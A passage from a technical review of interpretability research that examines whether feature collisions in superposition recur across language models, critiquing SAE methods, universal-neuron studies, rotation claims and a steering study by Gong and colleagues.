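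About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word, but the dataset consisted entirely of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual polysemanticity score for shared words, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost that label, so the results do not imply that most polysemantic neurons just detect words. They describe the correction as conservative, and it requires labelled meanings.

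SAEs do not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. However, some of these latents may not be word detectors either. One that Ait Hou and Hwa highlight responded to 232 different words regardless of meaning and fired on 47.5% of all inputs, which seems too broad for a detector of any particular word.

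Homographs could easily make collisions appear to recur across models. English text uses "bank" for both lenders and riversides, so a neuron or latent that covers both senses could appear in every model trained on English, even if each had room to represent them separately. A shared collision between lending and rivers would be more convincing if it persisted in sentences without the word "bank".

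### SAEs on untrained transformers

An SAE can produce plausible latents even when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random weights. They used a language model to describe what each latent responds to, then predict from that description where the latent would fire. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones.

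In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while latents in random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores do not show that SAEs capture what trained models have learned, not that SAEs fail to capture it.

They suggest that the scores may be similar because an untrained network can pass on superposition already present in its input. If a layer's input is a sparse sum of feature directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a sum of different directions with the same sparse strengths. In their toy experiments, random networks sometimes even made the data look sparser.

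Directions close to random can score well for interpretability on trained models too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) forced each decoder column of an SAE to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the latents of this SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted SAE. Good interpretability scores therefore do not validate the angles between decoder columns in a Gram matrix.

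On artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, three of the four SAE types tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, and the SAEs found almost only the most frequent ones. A Gram matrix built from such SAEs would therefore miss collisions between rare features.

If decoder columns stay near their starting directions, SAEs with the same seed may agree for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that the shared seed explains earlier success in matching latents between layers of the Gemma 2 models.

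Checking whether a latent reappears across SAE seeds is a stricter test than checking whether it is interpretable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. A comparison of collisions could include the same control by running the whole procedure on untrained copies of both language models and counting the shared pairs.

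### Which false collisions would recur?

Some measurement errors would differ from one SAE to the next, but others would appear in both language models and look like recurrence.

**Split features.** Paulo and Belrose note that a larger SAE may replace one general latent with several specific ones. An SAE might represent "mentions a city" with separate latents for French and German cities. If each decoder column is an equal mixture of a shared city direction and its own perpendicular direction, the cosine between the two columns is 0.5. This would count as a strong collision, but the two latents are variants of one feature. Two SAEs of similar size could split the feature the same way in both language models.

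An SAE can mix correlated features when it uses too few latents at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE to use an average of 1.8 latents on a toy model with an average of 2 active features. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four absorbed some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed some of the opposite direction. Without correlation, there was no mixing. Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real language model. If it is set too low for two models trained on similar text, both SAEs could turn the same correlations into the same false collisions.

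Latents that respond to a homograph in all its senses can link unrelated concepts in every model trained on the same language. For example, a latent for "bank" can link lending with rivers. Comparing only concepts with unrelated meanings would not remove these pairs, so one would also have to exclude concepts that share a word.

Arbitrary directions in a shared subspace would mostly hide recurrence. If twenty latents have random directions in a plane, about 74% of their 190 pairs, or roughly 140, collide with an absolute cosine above 0.4. A second SAE could find the same plane but learn different directions in it, so a different set of pairs would collide. Comparing whole subspaces would avoid this error but would not identify which individual features interfere.

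The errors go in both directions, so a count of the colliding pairs shared by two language models is hard to interpret without a second SAE for each model. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 18% of their colliding pairs, then an overlap of 15% between two different models would be close to the most the method could detect.

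## Do independently trained models share neurons or the arrangement of their directions?

Researchers can compare neurons across two models without an SAE if they run both models on the same text and record how active each neuron is on each token. This shows whether the same mixtures of features end up on single neurons, but not whether the same feature directions overlap. Testing for that overlap requires comparing the whole arrangement of directions in each model.

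### Between 1% and 5% of neurons recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other models and averaged the four values.

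In a large layer, some neuron will correlate with almost anything, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each neuron's highest correlation. To get the baseline, they mixed the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer, and searched for the highest correlation again. The mixed layer carries the same information but no longer has the original neurons, so the difference between the two values, called the excess correlation, measures agreement specific to individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

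By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues compared each model only with others that had the same architecture and training data, choosing these as the most favourable conditions. Models that differ in more than their seed would probably share even fewer neurons.

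Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. One lowers the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. The activations of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as a sum of many small contributions would.

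*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined when universal neurons emerge by comparing five GPT-2 small models at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. The universal share rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%, so most of these neurons had already formed in the first quarter of training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

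Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Doing the same to all the other neurons reportedly changed the predictions very little. This result is surprising because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, and it deserves replication.

### Most mixtures do not recur neuron by neuron

If the neurons that recur are mostly monosemantic, most polysemantic mixtures must be specific to one training run. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A model trained from another seed would probably not have a neuron that responds to the same four kinds of text.

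But two features could share a neuron in both models without those neurons passing this test. Suppose a neuron in one model adds up four independent features of equal variance, and a neuron in another model adds up two of those and two others. The correlation between the neurons is 2/4 = 0.5, and subtracting any positive baseline puts it below the threshold. The results are therefore evidence that whole mixtures don't widely recur, but particular pairs could still recur inside different mixtures. The models could also share the angles between feature directions, since a rotation changes the mixtures but not the cosines of those angles.

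### Token embeddings have similar angles within a model family

Two models with the same tokenizer have embeddings for the same tokens, so we can compare the angles between embeddings in one model with those in the other without first matching vectors. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took the same 20,000 random tokens in each model and computed the cosine between every pair, about 200 million pairs. They then correlated these cosines between models. This is the entry-by-entry comparison of Gram matrices described earlier, with tokens in place of features.

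The correlations were high between most models in the GPT-2 family and in Meta's Llama 3 family, despite the models' different widths. They were low in Google's Gemma 2 family, and Lee and colleagues could not determine why. The larger Llama 3 models use separate input vectors for reading tokens and output vectors for scoring the next token. Only the angles between the output vectors were similar across these models.

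The models within a family are not fully independent. Lee and colleagues assume that the models' training data overlap heavily, and Meta produced the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning its 8B model. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence that similar angles arise in separate training runs.

Lee and colleagues also approximated each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights across models. Most tokens had very similar weights in different models. A few had weights with nothing in common, possibly because those tokens very rarely occurred in the training data and their vectors stayed close to their random starting values.

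Agreement across model families is weaker but still well above chance. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared three families of multilingual models on 45,000 tokens common to all of them, and counted how many of a token's 100 nearest neighbours two models shared. Models in the XLM-R family shared up to 60 neighbours. The smallest BLOOM model examined shared only 5 to 10 with other models, but the average expected by chance is about 0.2.

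These results show that angles can recur, which the training objective alone does not guarantee. They provide less evidence about collisions between unrelated concepts. In GPT-2 medium, the nearest neighbours of "Nissan" include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota", and any model trained on English text would be expected to place car makers together. A correlation over all pairs of tokens combines such cases with accidental overlaps. Tokens also differ from features, since a token's vector can be the sum of many feature directions.

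### SAE latents span similar spaces but differ in their distances

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared estimated feature directions instead. They ran two language models on the same text and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most, without training a new matching model. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs without a shared keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

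They compared the decoder columns of the remaining pairs with two measures that rotation doesn't affect. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations of the columns' entries in one model that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other, then averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances.

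The two measures gave very different scores. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings.

RSA is more relevant to collisions than SVCCA. The squared distance between two columns of length 1 is 2 − 2 × their cosine, so comparing distances amounts to comparing the Gram matrices. SVCCA can be high whenever some linear map relates the two sets of columns, even one that turns a cosine of 0 into 0.6, as in the stretched example earlier. A rank correlation of about 0.2 is far above chance, but it leaves about 96% of the variation in the ranking of distances unexplained. Some of that shortfall must come from the SAEs, which disagree even when trained on the same language model. On the other hand, the score covers only pairs of latents that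 Lan and colleagues selected for a recognisable shared meaning.

Lan and colleagues also examined groups of related latents. For 24 latents about emotions in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83, and it fell to 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs within the group. For 32 latents about countries, it fell from 0.72 to 0.14. Shuffling changes only how the latents in a group are paired, so the two models share more than which latents belong to the group. In a comparison of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, however, the score for countries was 0.39, not significantly above the shuffled average of 0.17.

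### Models agree on neighbours more than on distances

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader claim about shared arrangements, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world, even when one model processes text and another images. As part of their evidence, they found that similarity scores between language and vision models rose with model size.

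Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why such scores could rise without any convergence. First, measures that compare the similarities between all inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and these scores grow with the width of the models relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs and thus more chances of a high score.

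Gröger and colleagues corrected for this with a method similar to the shuffled matches described earlier. They shuffled one model's inputs, so that its representation of one input was compared with the other model's representation of a different input. They repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and set the new zero at roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

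They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for a local measure, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Two unrelated models would share only about 1% of these neighbours, whatever their width.

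More capable models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines this contrast, measuring relations and distances separately. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that two models usually agree more on an input's ten nearest neighbours in their SAE latents than in their original representations, especially if one model processes text and the other images.

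These experiments mostly compared models of different modalities, and two language models may well agree more closely. A more serious limitation for studying collisions is that the experiments compared neighbouring inputs, not neighbouring features. Inputs are close mainly because they share features, and interference changes their similarity only a little. Suppose two texts each activate 20 features with value 1 and share 10 of them. If the feature directions are random in 512 dimensions, the inner product of the two activation vectors is 10 from the shared features, plus or minus about 1 from interference. Two models could therefore agree on almost all neighbours even if entirely different features collided in each. Lim and colleagues see a parallel between these experiments and their own finding that latents in crowded regions recur more often, but they call it only an analogy because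 their neighbours are latents.

### Is one model a rotated copy of another?

If the activations of two models differed only by a rotation, every cosine between feature directions would be the same in both, and all collisions would recur. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that the activations of transformers with the same architecture but different training seeds do approximately differ only by a rotation.

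McCann tested the idea on nine versions of Pythia-70M, each trained from a different seed, by training an SAE on one model and applying it to the activations of another. McCann measured success by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. The unchanged SAE reconstructed the other models' activations very poorly, scoring below 0 in most layers.

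McCann then looked for the rotation that brought the second model's activations as close as possible to the first model's on the same text. Finding this rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution that takes little computation. After the rotation, the same SAE reconstructed the second model's activations well. The ranges below cover the points in the residual stream where McCann compared the models.

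| Measure on Pythia-70M | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation between a latent's activations on the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A small transformer trained to match brackets gave a similar result. For models trained entirely separately, explained variance rose from between −1.53 and −0.58 to about 0.97 or more.

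The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This is unsurprising, since each model starts from its own random weights and nothing in training ties its axes to another model's. Fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of activations could also give a random-looking result, so the evidence for shared structure is the improvement after the rotation. The table shows that this improvement is incomplete. A latent that fired on the same tokens in both models would have a correlation close to 1, but at most points the majority of latents did not reach 0.5.

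McCann attributes the remaining disagreement to a smaller difference between the models that no rotation can remove. Such a difference can change the cosines between directions, so the result does not establish that collisions recur. One could test whether they do without fitting a rotation, by matching latents across models through their activations and checking whether the cosines between latents in one model are similar to those between their matches in the other.

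### Cosines of 0.9 do not fit a random rotation

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each of the nine models and compared their decoder columns without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders are similar across models, while the encoders use rotated frames.

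These high cosines are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the activations rotate, the decoder columns that reconstruct them should rotate too. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a column's best match among 4,096 would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. Real dictionaries are less evenly spread than random directions, but not by enough to explain the high cosines, since Lim and colleagues' randomly rotated Pythia-70M dictionary produced no match above 0.7. A mean direction shared by all columns would not explain them either, because the rotation would move it too.

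A likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and moved little during training. McCann trained them on about 66,000 tokens (256 sequences of 256), while Lim and colleagues used up to a billion. If two copies of a column drift independently from the same starting direction, and each keeps a cosine of *c* with it, the cosine between the copies is about *c*². An average match of 0.92 would require *c* to be about 0.96. Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can perform well even if their columns stay close to their random starting directions.

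McCann does not state whether the SAEs shared a seed, so this explanation is a conjecture. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds would test it. If the best matches then fell to around 0.2, the original cosines would have come from the SAEs' starting weights. The claim of a random rotation is the better supported of the two findings, because the failure of the unrotated SAE is independent evidence that the models use different frames. McCann nevertheless asks readers to scrutinise that claim in particular in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work for a general technical audience.

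A shared starting point would also distort any count of collisions. If the SAEs' columns barely moved during training, most of the angles between them would be left over from the starting point, so the SAEs would have nearly the same Gram matrix. Comparing them would show almost perfect recurrence, whatever the language models had learned.

### High explained variance can hide disagreement about rare features

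High explained variance after the rotation mainly shows that the rotation has lined up the directions in which the activations vary most. In the bracket-matching models, McCann also applied the SAE to artificial noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations but contained no sparse features. The SAE still explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. For models with shared input and output weights, the explained variance after the rotation was 98% to 99%.

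Rare features contribute little to that variance. Suppose a layer represents 100 common features, each present on 10% of tokens, and 1,000 rare ones, each present on 0.01%. All have value 1 when present, and their directions are nearly orthogonal. A feature present with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, so the common features together contribute 9 and the rare ones about 0.1. An SAE that reconstructs every common feature perfectly but misses all the rare ones, which are 91% of the features, would still explain about 99% of the variance.

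Gerasimov and colleagues could remove the unstable latents with little effect on the reconstruction, which fits this pattern. So two SAEs, or two language models, can look almost identical by this measure even when many of their rare features differ.

The effect on pairs is even larger. The 1,100 features in the example form 604,450 pairs, and only 4,950 of these (0.8%) consist of two common features. Explained variance could be close to 0.99 even if the cosines of all the other pairs were completely different in the second model.

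## Do unrelated concepts interfere in the same pairs in different models?

Two models can agree on the overall arrangement of their directions and still differ in which unrelated concepts collide. Gong and colleagues tested this most directly, in a study of two small language models presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They listed pairs of features that overlap strongly in both models but have dissimilar descriptions. They then checked whether words linked to such collisions also shift the predictions of three larger models. On their conference poster, they conclude that superposition in large language models "is NOT random".

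They present this as a challenge to theories that treat polysemantic neurons as accidents of training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, for example, attributes some polysemantic neurons to the random starting weights. Collisions that arose this way would differ between training runs, so an unusually large number of shared ones would need another explanation. Both accounts could still be true, since chance could cause some collisions and something common to all models the others.

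### Building a list of shared pairs

The two small models were Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, which come from different organisations and differ in training data and architecture. Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability data, offered SAEs for every layer of both. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs. Gong and colleagues measured the interference between two latents by the cosine between their decoder columns.

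To measure meaning, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each latent based on the texts that activate it most, and used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each description into a vector. They measured the similarity of two descriptions by the cosine between their vectors. A pair counted as a collision between unrelated concepts if its decoder cosine was above 0.4 and its description similarity was below 0.4. To find pairs that occur in both models, they again compared descriptions rather than checking whether latents fire on the same tokens.

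The resulting pairs include "New Guinea" with file compression, the cloudiness of liquids with particular musicians, and Beethoven with expressions of annoyance. Such pairs are rare. Few latents have any partner with a cosine similarity above 0.4, and most of those partners have a similar meaning.

A decoder cosine of 0.4 is far above what random directions would produce, but the limit on description similarity is less strict. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which unrelated concepts typically had similarities of 0.05 to 0.30 in the same embedding model. A pair at 0.35 counts as unrelated even though its descriptions are more alike than those of most unrelated concepts. Which model writes the descriptions seems to matter less, since the similarities between latents were much the same when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the descriptions for one layer of Pythia-70M.

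### How unrelated are the pairs?

Gong and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to judge whether the latents in 459,229 of these pairs were related. They gave the models both descriptions and five texts that strongly activate each latent, and told them to accept any relation, even one as loose as that between a boat and sand. At least one model found a relation in 27.7% of the pairs, and neither found one in the other 72.3%.

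| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related according to DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Related according to GPT-5-mini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| Same answer from both | 80.3% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.408 | 0.221 | – |

Much of the 81% agreement could be due to chance, because both models answered "unrelated" most of the time. If each had answered at random but at the same rates, they would still have agreed on about 67% of the Pythia pairs and 79% of the GPT-2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is low here on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table also implies that both models found a relation in only about 8.6% of all pairs. The share of related pairs could therefore be 9% or 28% depending on the judge, and both models may have missed some relations.

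Several of the relations they did find concern spelling and are further examples of the homograph problem. One pair joins playing cards with studies in economics, apparently because an economist is called Card. Another joins the letters "acher" with research on the minimum wage, where one author is called Wascher.

In a second test, Gong and colleagues compared colliding pairs with pairs that do not collide. For each sampled collision, they looked for another pair in the same layer with nearly the same description similarity but a decoder cosine below 0.1. GPT-5-mini chose the more related of the two pairs without being told which one collided. Across 3,800 comparisons, it chose the colliding pair 64.3% of the time. Guessing would give at most 50%, and the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain the result.

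Colliding pairs thus tend to be related in some way that description similarity doesn't capture. This supports the view that collisions are not random with respect to meaning, but it also suggests that some of the "unrelated" pairs are related. The comparison was also less controlled in GPT-2 Small, where the two description similarities could differ by up to 0.05, compared with 0.01 in Pythia-70M.

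### Side effects inside the small models

Overlap between decoder columns matters only if it affects what a model does. To test whether it does, Gong and colleagues picked target features and steered the small models along the directions of other features with different meanings. They tried several steering strengths and kept the most effective. They then measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards the tokens that most strongly activate the target feature, counting tokens with similar embeddings as partial successes.

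The effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. It remained in regressions that controlled for description similarity, so it does not come only from related meanings. Interference should produce this pattern, which is the best-supported result of the study.

Two features can have the same cosine in two models but side effects of different sizes. On the main measure, the effect was about a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. Gong and colleagues suspected that many target features in GPT-2 Small had little influence on the output. When they kept only targets whose own direction had a clear effect, the gap shrank to about tenfold. On a second measure, which counts only the probability of the target's own top tokens, the effects were comparable.

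Gong and colleagues also steered with gradients, which describe how a layer's activations depend on a token that strongly activates the interfering feature. The effects were about ten times as large as those from steering with decoder columns. But the degree of interference now made little difference, and vectors from interfering features worked better than vectors from the target feature itself. If overlap with the target caused the effect, the target's own vector should have worked best. They suggest that the gradients are not tied to the interference levels of the SAE. If so, the strength of these effects is not evidence about collisions.

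Another experiment changed single neurons instead of directions. Neurons connected to many groups of features influenced the output more than those connected to few. Amplifying neurons with more than 500 connections had a very large effect, while switching them off had little. If other models also have a few such highly connected neurons, many collisions could involve them, and a comparison of two models should account for this.

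### Gains of a few percentage points in larger models

The larger models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the tests on them used prompts, which require no access to a model's internals. Gong and colleagues defined eight categories of target words, such as locations and animals, and for each one collected unfinished sentences that a word from the category could naturally complete. They then added other words to the prompt and counted how often words from the category rose into the model's top predictions.

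The added words came from three sets. High-interference words strongly activate features whose cosine similarity with a target feature in the small models is above 0.5. Low-interference words strongly activate features whose cosine similarity with the target is between 0.2 and 0.5. The remaining words form the random set.

For locations on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 20.8% with high-interference words, 19.6% with low-interference words and 18.2% with random words. High-interference words therefore raised the rate by 2.6 percentage points over random words, and low-interference words raised it by 1.4 points, more than half as much.

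Gong and colleagues classify locations, numbers and science as the categories that generalise well. The table shows the difference between high-interference and random words in the other five categories, where success meant entering the top 30 predictions.

| Target category | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −3.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
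| Animal | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9 | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| Emotion | +5.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Colour | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −2.1 |
| Time | +4.0 | +10.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +1.5 |

*Differences in percentage points, calculated from the success rates that Gong and colleagues report.*

Even here, high-interference words did slightly better on average. Across the fifteen results for the larger models, they scored 0.9 points higher than random words, while low-interference words scored 0.2 points higher than random words. Eleven of the fifteen differences are positive. If positive and negative differences were equally likely and the results were independent, eleven or more would be positive about 6% of the time. But results that use the same words are not independent.

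The results by category are harder to reconcile with shared collisions. Time words showed the largest gain in GPT-2 Small and a clear one in Pythia-70M, but none in either Llama model. For animals, high-interference words did worse than random ones in both small models but better in all three larger ones. Because the small source models did not show this advantage for animal words, it cannot have carried over from them in any simple way. The small models were tested on their own sets of words and the larger models on a combined set, so their results are not strictly comparable.

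Some of the differences are statistically significant, such as the gain for persons on Llama-3.1-8B (*p* < 0.001). But low-interference words raised the rate there almost as much as high-interference words did, by 2.2 points compared with 2.3. Words that name persons raised it from 16.9% to 38.9%, about ten times the gain from high-interference words.

The test also gave odd results on Gemma-2-9B. Adding location words should make further locations more likely, but the success rate was 10.2%, compared with 10.7% for random words. For animals, adding animal words lowered the success rate from 38.5% to 26.1%. If the most direct intervention fails, small gains from indirect ones are hard to interpret.

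An earlier version of the paper reported relatively larger gains. It used only words linked to collisions in both small models, and success meant entering the top ten predictions. In one category, success rates across the two small and two larger models were 5.5% to 12.3% for high-interference words and 3.4% to 7.0% for random ones. This is some evidence that requiring agreement between the source models helps. However, the later version covers more categories, and its appendix describes combining the two models' sets instead of taking their overlap.

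In the earlier version, Gong and colleagues reported a much higher figure for gradient steering, which brought relevant tokens into the top ten predictions of Llama-3.1-8B more than 95% of the time. The gradients came from Llama itself, so the method requires access to its internals, and the small models only helped to choose the texts. The degree of interference had hardly affected gradient steering in the small models, so a high success rate in Llama does not show that the same features collide there.

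The vectors also had broader effects. Gong and colleagues tested 174 of them at a quarter of their strength on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Accuracy fell for 149 of them. The average drop across all 174 was 2.8%, from a baseline of 77.2%.

### Words cannot isolate a collision

Every word activates many features, so a set of words only roughly represents one pair of overlapping features. In the location test in Pythia-70M, Gong and colleagues found 10,185 tokens that strongly activate a high-interference feature, but 9,535 of them also strongly activate a low-interference one. Removing this overlap left only 650 tokens in the high-interference set.

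Despite their name, the low-interference words also come from collisions, since a cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average for random directions in Pythia-70M. Their success is therefore not by itself evidence against the hypothesis, which predicts only that stronger collisions should have stronger effects. Stronger collisions did have a larger effect for locations on Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.2 points, but for time words on Gemma-2-9B, low-interference words gained 2.3 points and high-interference words only 1.5.

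Combining the word sets of both small models also includes words whose corresponding collision exists in only one of them. A gain in a larger model could then come from words unrelated to the list of shared pairs.

Prompts can also change predictions without any collision. In the earlier version of the study, many of the high-interference tokens the small models shared were line breaks and similar marks. A line break changes what kind of text a model predicts next, and a name or technical term may do the same. Random words control for the presence of extra text, but not for differences in frequency, grammar or typical context between the sets. A better control would match the sets on these properties and vary only the interference.

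A more direct test would be to look for the same overlaps inside a larger model. The Gemma Scope collection includes SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, so one could match latents by their activations and compare the cosines. Gong and colleagues looked for individual pairs in the larger models, but estimated their locations by comparing activation patterns. One pair, medical and cellular biology with punctuation and formatting, appeared at the start of Pythia-70M and close to the end of Llama-3.1-8B. Allowing a pair to appear in any layer creates many more chances to find it by accident.

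### What a shuffled baseline would add

A count of 459,229 pairs is hard to judge without knowing how many would appear by chance, and Gong and colleagues report no baseline from shuffled matches. They use random words and random steering directions to test whether an intervention has an effect, not whether two models share more collisions than expected by chance.

This omission matters when latents are matched by description, because many latents have similar descriptions. Suppose that each latent in one model has 20 acceptable counterparts in the other. A pair of latents then has 20 × 20 = 400 possible counterparts. If each of those pairs has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding, for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one collides is about 33%. About a third of all collisions would then appear to recur even if the two models arranged their features in unrelated ways.

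The numbers here are invented, but the annotation results suggest that the real matching wasn't one-to-one either. The per-model and overall rates imply that about four fifths of the annotated pairs came from Pythia-70M and one fifth from GPT-2 Small. If the matching were one-to-one, each model would have contributed the same number of pairs.

The earlier version of the study reports one overlap that can be compared with a rough baseline. For locations, it lists 1,309 high-interference tokens in Pythia-70M and 932 in GPT-2 Small, with 193 tokens on both lists. Two random lists of these sizes from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share about 24 tokens, so the overlap is about eight times what chance would produce. But if both lists came from the same pool of about 6,300 tokens, perhaps the most frequent ones, chance alone would produce an overlap of 193. The excess could therefore mean that the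 same kinds of token are prone to interference in both models, even if they collide with different features in each.

The shuffle described earlier, restricted to latents with similar frequencies and numbers of collisions, would distinguish between these possibilities. It would have to allow each latent as many counterparts as the real matching does. If the real count stayed well above the shuffled counts, even for pairs without a shared word, that would be good evidence that particular unrelated concepts collide in both models.

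A low excess would not rule out shared collisions, because unstable latents can hide them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this instability as a limitation, but they used only one public SAE at each point in each model.

The study is also harder to repeat because Gong and colleagues withheld their list of shared directions, which they worried others could use to manipulate models. They published their code and data, but anyone who wants to check the count must first rebuild the list. No one appears to have independently replicated the study yet.

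### Not accidental, but why?

Gong and colleagues interpret the shared pairs as signs of a "convergent, higher-order organization" of representations. Even if a shuffle confirmed that the two models share more collisions than chance predicts, it would not establish this stronger claim, because training on the same text can also produce shared collisions.

The two models were trained on some similar text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes a collection assembled in a similar way. If both collections contain the same economics papers, both models may link the same authors' names to the same topics. Such a collision would not be accidental, but a model trained on different text might not have it.

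The study has only one pair of source models, which differ in data, architecture and size. Any agreement between them is more striking as a result, but the study cannot identify its cause. The nine versions of Pythia-70M that McCann compared would be a useful complement because they differ only in training seed. If unrelated pairs do not recur even among those, agreement with GPT-2 Small would be more likely to come from loose matching.

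*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly attributed the side effects of steering to random superposition and made little effort to find regularities in them. GPT-5-mini's paired comparisons suggest that meaning accounts for at least some of the regularity. The evidence that truly unrelated pairs recur is much weaker. The judges found no relation in most of the pairs, but the study does not establish that those pairs occur in both models more often than expected by chance.

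### A cleaner test with known features

Many of these difficulties come from having to estimate features and match them across models. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided both by training small networks on an artificial task. Each input contains varying amounts of evidence for several classes, and the network must name the class with the most. The network has fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the class directions must overlap. The experimenters can read these directions from the weights, and class 3 in one network corresponds to class 3 in another.

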